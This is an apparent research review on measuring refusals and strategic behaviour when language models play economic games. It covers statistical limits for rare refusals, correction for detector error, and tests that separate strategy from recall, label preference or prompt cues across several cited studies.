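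All 1,353,104 planned requests in Huang's study completed, but Huang flags some configurations because the program decoded fewer full sets of answers than planned. These include the two with the largest apparent yes-no bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning and Claude Haiku 4.5. An undecoded answer could be a refusal or a formatting error, so researchers should report the number of decoded answers as well as completed requests, separately for each date and reasoning setting.

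### How three game studies handled refusals

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models play the ultimatum game. Their study and those by Affonso and by Cobben and colleagues each handled missing moves differently.

| Study | What happened to a reply without a move | What the study reports |
|---|---|---|
| Cobben and colleagues | It counted as a wrong answer. | Written refusals were 0.7% of responses, and at most 4.6% for any model. |
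| Affonso | The researcher excluded the trial. | Parse failures of all kinds were below 1%. |
| Araujo and Uhlig | The researchers discarded the reply. | They kept only "complete and consistent" responses and give no count of the rest. |

Cobben and colleagues are the most informative of the three because they report refusals separately, at 0.7% of responses. They counted a model as right if it chose the action that led to the highest total payoff for both players. In the main results each model played against itself, so a refusal by either copy could spoil a game. Refusals could therefore account for at most about 1.4 of the 39 percentage points by which the models fell short of a perfect score.

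The effect could be larger for a single model. Llama 3.2 3B, which refused most often, scored 72%. If each of its refusals spoiled a different game, they affected about 9% of its games, and its score without them could have been as high as 81%, the same as the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. The scoring rule could therefore account for the whole gap between the two. The 0.7% also covers only refusals written in words, so it leaves out any requests that a provider's filter stopped.

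Affonso found that cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, a 48-fold difference. Suppose 1% of each model's decisions were missing. If GPT-5 Nano had cooperated in all of its missing decisions and Opus 4.6 in none of its own, their cooperation rates would be 2.5% and 70.8%. The difference would fall only from 70 to 68 percentage points, but the ratio would fall from 48 to about 28. A few missing decisions can greatly change a ratio when one of the rates is close to zero.

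The number of missing trials may also be higher than the parse failure rate suggests. Affonso gives 54,560 trials for one part of the study and about 3,300 for the other, or about 57,900 in all, but reports a total of 51,906. Unfinished runs could explain the gap of about 10%, and so could exclusions, if the failure rate refers to single replies rather than whole trials. A ten-round game between two models has 20 replies, so if 0.5% of replies fail and each failure removes the whole trial, about 10% of trials disappear.

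Araujo and Uhlig's reply counts are harder to interpret. They tested 16 versions of the game, combining four amounts of money with four pairings of human and AI players. They ran each version 100 times at first and later settled on 50, so a complete set would have 1,600 or 800 replies. In the proposer's role, Gemma has exactly 1,600 and GPT-5 mini has 779. The other four models have between 1,200 and 1,500, which could reflect discarded replies, a mixture of 50 and 100 repetitions, or both.

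If GPT-5 mini received 800 requests, 21 replies are missing. Its average recorded offer was 7.5% of the money. The average would be 7.3% if it had offered nothing in all 21 missing cases, and 9.9% if it had offered everything. The average offer is low in either case, so the missing replies don't change that result.

The gap is more serious for DeepSeek in the responder's role. The published estimates imply that one of the four pairings of human and AI players has no usable responses. They could be missing because DeepSeek refused, its replies broke off early, or the researchers never sent the requests.

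The length limit plausibly cut some replies short. Most models had 200 tokens for the whole reply and DeepSeek had 2,000, and the required format put the explanation before the number. A model that explained its choice at length could reach the limit before stating it, and the researchers would then discard the reply as incomplete. The remaining data would favour short explanations, and if hesitant replies also tend to be longer, they would be excluded more often.

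## How high could the true refusal rate be when almost none are observed?

A researcher who has saved every reply and found no refusals in 200 games can calculate an upper limit, the highest refusal rate reasonably compatible with the data. The true rate may be above zero, because a model that refuses one game in 100 would still produce no refusals in 200 games about 13% of the time. If the games are independent and the detector misses nothing, the upper limit for 200 games is about 1.5%. The limit is higher if the detector misses refusals, and can be much higher if the 200 games are repeats of a few scenarios.

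### The exact limit and the rule of three

Let p be the true refusal rate. A single game passes without a refusal with probability 1 − p, so n independent games all do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were higher than this, fewer than 5% of such experiments would end without a refusal.

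The rule of three is a shortcut for the same calculation. Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n.

| Games without a refusal | Exact limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Medical researchers have long used this rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. It applies the rule to reports of keyhole surgery in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. The true risk could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one report and 12 in 100 in another, because the reports covered different numbers of operations.

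For 200 games, the upper limit rises from 1.5% with no refusals to about 2.3% with one and 3.1% with two. Statistical software may report 1.8% instead of 1.5% for zero refusals, because a two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.

An upper limit is higher than a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious 95% limits can backfire when people reuse them in later predictions or decisions. For example, if the limit is 1.5% and a company therefore plans for 15 refusals in its next 1,000 games, it is planning for nearly the worst case. The paper instead recommends a Bayesian analysis, which combines the zero count with earlier evidence about how often the event happens. The result shows how probable each possible rate is.

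### When the detector misses refusals

If a detector misses some refusals, the probability that a game produces a flagged refusal is the detector's recall times the true refusal rate, p. The 1.5% limit then applies to flagged refusals, and dividing it by recall gives the limit for all refusals. That limit is about 2.6% with the 56.4% recall that Quan and colleagues measured for a phrase list, and about 4.1% with the 36% recall in the check by Yang and colleagues.

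These figures assume perfect specificity, meaning that the detector never flags a game without a refusal. This assumption is cautious when the detector has flagged nothing, because a detector that produced false positives would be less likely to flag none of the 200 games. Allowing for false positives could therefore only lower the upper limit on the true refusal rate.

Recall is an estimate, often based on few refusals. The 56.4% recall estimate comes from 94 refusals, and true recall could plausibly be as low as 46%, which would raise the upper limit on the true refusal rate to 3.2%. The 36% estimate comes from 25 refusals, and true recall could be as low as 20%, which would raise the limit to 7.4%. Both checks used replies to harmful requests, so recall on game replies could fall outside these ranges.

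A researcher who has inserted known refusals into game transcripts can calculate a better limit. If the detector found 92 of 100 inserted refusals, the upper limit on the true refusal rate is 1.6%, or 1.7% at the low end of the range for recall. With only 200 short replies, having a person read them all is even simpler.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

When a detector does flag some replies, the researcher has to allow for false alarms as well as misses. The standard correction comes from medical testing. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how many people have a disease, and gave a formula to adjust it. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive the formula from the two ways in which a test can be positive. For refusals,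 the derivation goes as follows:

1. A detector flags real refusals at a rate of recall × p.
2. It flags other replies at a rate of (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).
3. The observed rate is the sum of the two, which rearranges to p × (recall + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity).
4. Solving for p gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

The phrase list tested by Quan and colleagues had a recall of 0.564 and a specificity of 0.962. If it flagged 40 of 1,000 game replies, the observed rate would be 4%, and the corrected rate would be 0.002 / 0.526, or about 0.4%. The correction is large because, at that specificity, the list would flag about 38 of 1,000 replies even if the model never refused.

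But the corrected 0.4% is much less precise than it looks. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to model judges and adds a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in recall and specificity. In this example, the interval runs from 0% to about 7%. About nine tenths of the uncertainty comes from specificity, which Quan and colleagues estimated from 106 non-refusals. Hand-labelling more non-refusals would therefore narrow the interval far more than collecting more game replies, which would barely change it.

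Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing hand-labelling between refusals and non-refusals. If a detector is about equally accurate on both and flags 4% of replies, the rule gives about 24 labelled non-refusals for every labelled refusal. When the detector has flagged nothing, labelled refusals matter more, because the upper limit on the true refusal rate then depends on recall, the share of true refusals the detector catches.

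For rare refusals, it may be better to have people label a random sample of replies than to use a detector. Lee and colleagues work out when correcting a judge's estimate for its errors gives a more precise result than using the same number of human labels on a random sample. If recall is perfect and data are plentiful, the false-alarm rate must be no higher than roughly the true refusal rate. A detector for a model that refuses 1% of games would therefore need a specificity of at least about 99%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better, was accurate enough for correction to give the more precise estimate, though one judge was on another benchmark. Spotting a refusal is usually easier than choosing the better of two answers, but the required specificity is also very high.

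### When the corrected rate is negative

If the same phrase list flags none of 200 game replies, the formula gives (0 + 0.962 − 1) / 0.526, or about −7%. Edwards and colleagues explain that a negative result means no true rate could have produced the observed one with those values of recall and specificity.

With a specificity of 0.962, the list should have raised about eight false alarms in 200 games, and the chance of it raising none is about 1 in 2,300. The validation sample may have underestimated specificity. Its 4 false alarms among 106 replies are compatible with a specificity of up to about 98.5%, at which the list would raise no false alarms in 200 games about 5% of the time. A more likely explanation is that the measured error rates don't apply to these games. Quan and colleagues measured them on replies to requests for toxin designs, and a one-word move is too short to contain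 a refusal phrase.

Rounding the negative estimate up to zero would hide this warning. If specificity differs between toxin requests and games, recall may too, which puts the 2.6% limit in doubt.

### Newer methods and comparisons between models

Prediction-powered inference, a newer alternative, corrects the observed rate without estimating recall and specificity. It adds the detector's average error in a hand-labelled sample to the share of replies that the detector flagged. Suppose a detector flags 40 of 5,000 replies, or 0.8%. In a random sample of another 500 replies, it flags 4 (0.8%), while human readers find 6 refusals (1.2%). The detector's rate in the sample is 0.4 percentage points too low, so the corrected rate for the 5,000 replies is 1.2%.

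Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. The proof assumes that the labelled replies are a random sample of the same material. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if refusals are more or less common in the labelled sample than in the experiment, while the Rogan-Gladen correction does not, provided the detector's error rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference therefore suits a random sample of game replies, and the Rogan-Gladen correction suits a validation set with many inserted refusals.

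Neither method adds much when there are no observed refusals. If the detector flags no replies and people find no refusals in the 500 replies they read, prediction-powered inference gives a rate of zero with a standard error of zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. The rule of three, applied to those 500 replies, gives an upper limit of 0.6% regardless of the detector's recall.

Correcting a comparison between two models is riskier, because a detector may classify one model's replies more accurately than the other's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which Mistral Large graded biology answers from two models. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the uncorrected grades put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind,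 with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

The correction made things worse because it divides by recall + specificity − 1, which was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Dividing by such small numbers magnifies any error in the numerator. When Fiedler used separate error rates for each model, the estimated difference was close to zero, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. A refined form of prediction-powered inference, with hand-labelled answers from each model, got the direction right and gave a much narrower interval. But it put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points excluded the true difference of 4.8.

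Applying the same refusal correction to every model can fail in the same way if the models word their refusals differently. Fiedler recommends reporting recall and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals, and making a weaker claim when they are low or differ widely between models. He also found that near-ties are fragile even when the error rates look similar, and two refusal rates close to zero are a near-tie.

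### Repeated runs of the same scenario

The limit of 1.5% assumes 200 independent games. Many experiments instead run each of 20 scenarios ten times. If a model always gives the same kind of reply to a given scenario, the nine extra runs add no information, so there are effectively only 20 trials and the limit rises to about 14%.

Most experiments fall between these extremes. A common approximation for the effective sample size is n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ), where m is the number of runs per scenario. The correlation ρ is 0 if runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different ones, and 1 if they always agree.

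| Correlation between runs (ρ) | Effective number of games | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 105 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 36 | 7.9% |
| 1 | 20 | 13.9% |

The researcher can't estimate ρ from an experiment without refusals, because all 200 outcomes are the same. The cautious choice is to count scenarios instead of games. The 14% limit then holds however strongly the runs are correlated, as long as the 20 scenarios are a random sample of those the researcher wants to describe. Twenty copies of one prisoner's dilemma with different names would not meet that condition.

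Jordan's main experiment had a count of zero for compliance, not refusal. Opus 4.8 first answered a harmless question on the same topic, then complied with none of 600 requests, made up of 60 different requests repeated ten times each. The upper limit for the compliance rate is 0.5% if all 600 conversations count as independent, but 4.9% if only the 60 different requests do. Jordan calculated confidence intervals with a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new sets of requests from the data. This method normally handles repeats well, but it fails for a single rate with no events because every new set also contains only zeros.

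New scenarios usually add more information than repeats. The variance of an average rate has two parts:

variance = (variance between scenarios + variance between repeats / m) / number of scenarios

Adding scenarios reduces both the error from variation between scenarios and the noise from limited repeats, but adding repeats reduces only the noise. Jordan measured how much a previous refusal changed compliance with each request, and for eight of the nine models, 74% to 95% of the variation between requests was real rather than noise. For Opus 5, going from one repeat to ten with 60 requests narrowed the margin of error only from 12.9 to 8.6 percentage points. Going from 10 requests to 60 with ten repeats narrowed it from 19.4 to 8.7. With 60 requests, even unlimited repeats would leave a margin of about 8 points.

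These figures describe changes in compliance with sensitive requests and may differ for games. But a researcher who can run 200 games will generally learn more about the overall refusal rate from 200 different scenarios than from 20 scenarios run ten times each.

### How a pooled zero can hide a refused scenario

A low overall rate does not mean that every scenario has a low rate. Suppose one of 200 scenarios is about dividing a dead relative's savings, and a model refuses it 60% of the time but never refuses the others. A researcher who runs each scenario once has a 40% chance of seeing no refusals. The 1.5% limit would still be correct, since the average refusal rate is 0.3%, but it applies to the average, not the savings scenario. For that scenario, one game without a refusal gives an upper limit of 95%. Ten games without a refusal would lower it to 26%.

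Repeated runs help when the researcher needs to know about a particular scenario, but only if the detector recognises the refusals. If the model declines one of 20 scenarios in all ten runs with a polite deflection that isn't on the detector's phrase list, the table shows 0 refusals in 200 games when the true count is 10.

Refusals can easily cluster in this way, as they did in Huang's study of moral dilemmas. A table of refusals and runs for each scenario would show a cluster the detector found, and reading at least one reply per scenario could show one it missed.

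### Comparing two rates near zero

Suppose a model refuses none of 200 games about sales and none of 200 games about weapons. The true refusal rates could still differ. If they were 0.1% for sales and 1% for weapons, a tenfold difference, neither set of games would show a refusal about 11% of the time. The data can't give a useful estimate of the ratio between the rates, because any ratio is possible when both are close to zero.

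To show that two rates are practically equal, the researcher should first decide what difference would be too small to matter. If that is one percentage point, about 300 independent games without a refusal in each version would be enough, because each rate would have an upper limit of 1%, and two rates between 0% and 1% can't differ by more than one point. With a detector that finds only 56.4% of refusals, the researcher would need about 530 games in each version. If the model words its refusals differently in the two versions, the detector's recall may also differ, and the version with the lower recall needs more games.

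Comparisons can also become incoherent when researchers use one method for zero counts and another for the rest, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns. Suppose model A refuses none of 200 games and model B refuses two of 200. A table that gives the upper limit for A and the raw rate for B would show 1.5% for A and 1.0% for B, so A would seem to refuse more often even though it never refused. The upper limits are 1.5% for A and 3.1% for B.

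## What does a near-zero refusal rate say about whether a model is playing strategically?

A refusal rate near zero shows that a model almost always gave a move, but very little about why it chose that move. This is true even if the researcher saved every reply, left room for refusals and checked the detector. A model that never refuses may still be following a hint in the prompt or repeating a textbook answer. To find out whether it plays strategically, a researcher has to change the game and see whether the moves shift in the direction strategic play predicts.

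### What strategic behaviour predicts

*A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2018) notes that strategic agents are usually distinguished from nonstrategic ones by whether they model other agents, but that this boundary has been hard to define precisely. Researchers can't directly observe whether a language model is modelling another player, but they can test whether its moves are consistent with doing so. A strategic player's choices depend on the payoffs, the other player's likely moves and, in a repeated game, future rounds.

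The choices must also change in the direction that the player's objective implies, so the prompt should state that objective. Giving away 5 of 10 dollars in the dictator game is a mistake for a player told to earn as much as possible, but not for one told to be fair.

The stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by matching the other, gives exact predictions. In the version used in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), both players get 5 points if both choose A and 1 point if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chose B gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Let q be the chance that the other player chooses A. Then

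average payoff from A = 5q

average payoff from B = 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q

A is better when q is above 1/3. A player who expects the other player to choose A 40% of the time should therefore choose A. If the researcher raises the payoff of 3 to 4, the cut-off rises to 1/2, and the same player should switch to B.

The chance of further rounds matters in a similar way. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose the game continues after each round with probability δ, and each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. Cooperating throughout earns an average total of 3 / (1 − δ). Defecting at once earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an average total of 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Cooperating earns at least as much as defecting when δ is 0.5 or higher.

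In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who wants only points should defect against every opponent. A model that always defects in this game may be strategic or may have a habit of defecting, so a useful test needs a game in which the best move changes.

### Why an answer is weak evidence

A refusal rate that is really near zero rules out missing moves and miscounted refusals as explanations of a result. If a model gives a move in 199 of 200 games, the missing move can shift its cooperation rate by at most half a percentage point, and the researcher can't have mistaken many open refusals for defections. But the low rate doesn't rule out any explanation of why the model chose its moves.

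Suppose a strategic player gives a move 99% of the time, and an obedient model that ignores the payoffs gives one 97% of the time. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another, is 0.99 / 0.97, or about 1.02. After seeing a move, a researcher who started with even odds would put the probability that the model is playing strategically at 50.5%.

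The strength of the evidence from many games without a refusal depends on how often we assume strategic and obedient models answer. If a strategic model answers 99% of the time and an obedient one 97%, 200 independent games without a refusal favour strategy by (0.99 / 0.97)²⁰⁰, or about 59 to 1. If the obedient model instead answers 99.5% of the time, the same 200 games favour obedience by about 2.7 to 1. Researchers don't know these rates precisely enough to choose between such assumptions, and an obedient model could easily refuse less often than a strategic one.

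Changing the payoffs can distinguish strategic play from a fixed habit much better than a near-zero refusal rate can. Suppose a strategic player switches its move in response 80% of the time, while a model with a fixed habit switches by chance 10% of the time. Observing one switch then gives a likelihood ratio of 8, which raises the probability of strategic play from 50% to 89%.

### Six rival explanations

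The table pairs each rival explanation with a test that could expose it.

| Explanation | What the model does | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Picks the move that the prompt recommends | Remove the recommendation, or recommend a different move |
| Trained niceness | Shares or cooperates because training rewarded kindness | Change the payoffs so that kindness costs more or protects against nothing |
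| Recall | Repeats the standard answer to a well-known game | Disguise the game, or change its payoffs so that the standard answer is wrong |
| Label or position preference | Prefers the letter A or the first option | Swap the labels and the order separately |
| Misunderstanding | Misreads who gets what | Ask comprehension questions before the game |
| Strategy supplied by the prompt | Adopts a plan that the wording suggests | Reword the prompt without changing the game |

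Several explanations can be true at once. A model may recognise the prisoner's dilemma, recall that defection is the standard answer and still work out the payoffs correctly. The tests measure how much of its behaviour would stay the same if it couldn't recall that answer.

### Generosity or fear of rejection

Comparing a model's offers in the ultimatum and dictator games is a way to separate generosity from strategy. A generous player gives money in both games, but a low offer risks rejection only in the ultimatum game. A proposer who cares about earnings should therefore offer at least as much in the ultimatum game as in the dictator game.

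Polachek, Romano and Tonguc ran this contrast on ten models in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (2026). They used five amounts of money, from 20 to 200,000 rupees, and told the model that it already had either nothing or 493 rupees. They sent each model 150 requests per combination in each game, for a total of 3,000. The table gives the average share offered, calculated from the published results for the five amounts, and the number of replies missing from the analysis.

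| Model | Dictator game | Ultimatum game | Missing replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 45% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% | 524 |
| Opus 4.1 | 3% | 19% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% | 4 |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% | 9 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% | 0 |

The first five models offered more in the ultimatum game, as a strategic proposer would, and the other five offered less. (The paper's appendix lists the identifiers of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 for the models it calls GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, so the exact versions are uncertain.)

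The number of missing replies did not predict which models passed. Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K1.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a usable number every time and failed the test. GPT-3.5 Turbo passed with 17% of its replies missing, but those replies could have reversed its result. Depending on the missing offers, its average could be anywhere from 12% to 29% in the dictator game and from 20% to 38% in the ultimatum game. The researchers omitted replies that strayed too far from the instruction to return only a number, so some of the missing replies may have been refusals and others badly formatted offers.

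Some results differ from the averages. At 2,000 rupees, Sonnet 4.5 offered 40% in the ultimatum game and 20% in the dictator game, which is the strategic pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the opposite pattern at 200,000 rupees.

Both prompts also include a recommendation to make the lowest possible offer, which makes the result harder to interpret. Polachek and colleagues took the ultimatum instructions from an earlier experiment with people, whose designers wanted low offers so they could study how responders react. DeepSeek-R1's most common ultimatum offer was a single rupee, but the model may have calculated that offer itself or followed the recommendation. Running the same games without the recommendation would help distinguish between these explanations.

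Small changes to the prompt had large effects. Mentioning the 493 rupees lowered ultimatum offers by about 15 percentage points for GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 in the paper's regressions, although the responder faced the same choice. Wealth had no significant effect on human proposers' offers in the original experiment. Repeating the instruction to respond as a human just before asking for the number raised Kimi K1.5's ultimatum offers by about 30 points, as much as the gap between its offers in the two games. The researchers didn't repeat the instruction in the dictator prompt, so it is unclear whether doing so in both games would have closed the gap.

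With the added sentence, Sonnet 4.5 offered exactly 30% in all 1,500 replies, regardless of the stakes or its wealth. Offering 30% may be a sensible way to avoid rejection, but a fixed habit would produce the same data.

### Changing payoffs in two ways

A strong test includes one change that should alter a model's moves and another that should not. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, made both kinds of change in a prisoner's dilemma. They told nine models to maximise their own points and gave each model a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own. They sampled each decision ten times.

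Both players got 2 points for joint cooperation and 1 for joint defection. A lone defector got 3, and the other player got nothing. The researchers' theory of how a similarity score b could justify cooperation works as follows:

1. If the model defects, the other player also defects, and the model gets 1 point.
2. If the model cooperates, there is a chance b that the other player does the same, which gives the model 2 points. Otherwise the other player defects and the model gets nothing.
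3. Cooperating is therefore worth 2b on average, which is more than 1 when b is above 50%.

Six of the nine models roughly fitted this pattern. They always defected at a score of 0%, always cooperated at 100%, and reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. As expected, multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 made no qualitative difference, because it doesn't change which option is better. When the researchers raised the reward for joint cooperation from 2 to 5 points, without changing what a player loses by cooperating, the predicted cut-off fell to 20%. In this version and an even more generous one, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B cooperated almost every time once the score reached 10% to 30%.

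A fixed preference for cooperation, learned in training, can't easily explain these results, because it would also have led the models to cooperate when the prompt didn't mention similarity. Without that mention, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

Other results are harder to explain as strategic play. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a similarity score of 80%, but not at all at 100%. When the researchers described the score as a percentage difference instead of a similarity, Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%. Gemini and Claude also cooperated when told that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which can't help predict how another player will act. A model can therefore respond sensibly to payoffs and still treat an irrelevant number as a reason to cooperate.

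GPT-5.4 mini's defection at every score doesn't show that it lacked a strategy. A player who considers only what its choice can cause should always defect in this game. The argument for cooperating depends on treating a player's own choice as evidence about what a similar player will do, and philosophers disagree about whether that is rational.

### Does the future change the moves?

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied sellers' patience in a pricing game. Two copies of a DeepSeek model set prices for competing sellers over up to 1,000 periods, with ten runs per condition. The prompt gave each seller a discount factor, the weight to put on the next period's profit relative to the current one. The factor was 0.95 for patient sellers and 0 for short-sighted ones.

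The researchers first checked that the model could do the task. When they gave it the demand and profit formulas for a single round, its prices came within 5% of the theoretical benchmarks for a monopoly and for two competitors. With the formulas hidden, it learned the monopoly price to within 1% from repeated feedback. The main results are therefore unlikely to be due to the model misunderstanding the task.

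| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | $1.47 | About 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% |

Theory predicts this order, because a high price can last only if both sellers care enough about future profits to resist undercutting each other. Theory also predicts low prices when a seller can't reliably spot undercutting, and the average price was only 7% above the competitive level when one seller couldn't see its rival's past prices.

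Models don't always respond so consistently to future rounds. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had six older models play a prisoner's dilemma taken from an experiment with people. Some prompts gave a fixed number of rounds, and others gave the probability of another round.

| What the players knew | Cooperation by people | Cooperation by models |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one round | 10.3% | 16.2% |
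| 0% chance of another round | 9.2% | 33.3% |
| 50% chance | 27.4% | 38.4% |
| 75% chance | 37.6% | 37.8% |

The first two rows describe the same game, and people treated them almost identically. The models cooperated twice as often when the prompt mentioned a future round that could never happen. Their cooperation barely changed as the chance of another round rose to 75%, although selfish players can sustain cooperation with these payoffs only when that chance is above about 54%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models responded more to the mention of a future than to its probability.

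The average combines models that behaved very differently. Claude 3.5 cooperated in 37.5% of the games with exactly one round and in all of the games with a 0% chance of another round. DeepSeek-R1 and o1 almost never cooperated in any version. Always defecting is correct in a single round and can also be reasonable in a longer game, so these data don't show whether the two reasoning models took future rounds into account.

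### When the prompt supplies the plan

Fish and colleagues ran a pricing experiment in which GPT-4 agents set prices for two sellers over 300 periods. They did 21 runs with each of two prompts, both of which told the agents to maximise long-run profit. The first prompt warned against actions that would undermine profitability. The second encouraged exploration and pointed out that undercutting a rival can increase sales. Neither mentioned collusion. Prices rose above the competitive level under both prompts, but were much higher under the first.

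*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first prompt and 29% with the second. The market was the same in both cases, so the wording made the difference. A researcher who had used only one of the prompts might have described the model as inclined to collude or as competitive, depending on which prompt it was.

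Sensitivity to wording doesn't rule out strategy, because a prompt can change what an agent expects its rival to do. The agents also responded to incentives. When Garra charged them expected damages for high prices, prices under the first prompt fell close to the competitive level, and the difference between the prompts was no longer statistically significant. A warning in the prompt, with no change to the payoffs, lowered prices less.

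### Labels, recall and comprehension

Swapping labels and changing their order are separate tests. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models favoured option A, which the prompt listed first. When the researchers reversed the order, the extra probability stayed with the letter A, so the preference was for the letter, not the position. The main experiment in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* always used the letters A and B in that order, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested whether this affected their results.

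Randomising the labels isn't enough if the researcher reports only the average. Suppose a model chooses A 90% of the time whatever A stands for, and A stands for cooperation in half of the games. The average cooperation rate is 50%, which looks like an even mixture of cooperation and defection. Reporting the two halves separately gives cooperation rates of 90% and 10%, which exposes the preference for A. Shuffling may also leave some bias, as it did in a card-choice task in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026).

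Recall is harder to rule out because textbooks and websites discuss the standard games at length. A researcher can disguise a game by changing its story and move names but keeping its structure. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) did this with noughts and crosses. In one disguise, players took numbers and tried to collect three from the same row, column or diagonal of a grid. With a variant of this disguise, one Gemini 3.1 model recognised the original game in only a quarter of its written reasoning, yet it still played almost perfectly. Recall of familiar positions therefore can't fully explain its skill. Some other models played worse in particular disguises, but no disguise made every model play badly.

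Disguising a familiar game can fail if the model converts it back into the original. Kundu and colleagues removed the numbers from their prisoner's dilemma and told models only which outcomes each player preferred. The models often supplied payoffs in their written reasoning, usually the standard ones. To test whether a model uses the payoffs, a researcher has to state numbers that would make the usual answer wrong.

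Comprehension questions should cover exact outcomes, such as "How many points do you get if you cooperate and the other player defects?" Researchers should ask them in a separate conversation as well as before the game, because answering them may prompt the model to think about payoffs it would otherwise have ignored. A correct answer shows that the model can read the payoffs, but not that it uses them when it chooses a move.

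### Changing the opponent

If a model is reasoning about the other player, it should respond differently to different opponents. Fixed computer opponents make this easier to test because they behave the same way towards every model. Affonso included opponents that always chose one option or alternated between two. A model should learn to predict both kinds.

Zheng and colleagues tested models at rock-paper-scissors against two computer opponents, each of which followed its main rule 80% of the time after a win or a loss. The first opponent repeated its move after winning and, after losing, switched to the move that would beat its previous one. Over 50 rounds, the models won an average of 4.5 more rounds than this opponent, while people won 2.0 more. The second opponent repeated its move after losing and, after winning, switched to the move its previous one would beat. People won an average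 of 6.4 more rounds than this opponent, but the models won 6.4 fewer.

The models' habits explain much of this difference. After a loss, they tended to switch to the move that their previous move beats. They did this against both opponents, but it worked against only one. A researcher who had tested only that opponent could have concluded that the models were better strategists than people.

Results from the repeated prisoner's dilemma are more favourable. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), models performed at least as well as the best of 240 classical strategies. When an opponent changed its strategy, the models detected the change within a few rounds and adjusted their own, although they adapted less well than people.

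*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) sets out a more demanding test with opponents at ten depths of reasoning. One of its games is the 11-20 game, in which each player asks for an amount from 11 to 20 and receives it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20, so the best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on. In one condition, the prompt describes how the opponent reasons. In the other, the model sees only the opponent's past moves and has to infer the reasoning from them. A model that succeeds only in the first condition can use a description of an opponent's reasoning but can't infer that reasoning from behaviour.

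### Are a model's stated reasons evidence?

Many models write out reasons for their moves, and researchers often quote these as evidence of strategy. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models reason in the repeated prisoner's dilemma instead of relying on memory, partly because their written explanations follow the opponent's pattern of play and adapt to it. But the researchers also found that the models had learned a great deal about published work on the game, which a model could use to write a convincing explanation for a move it would have made anyway.

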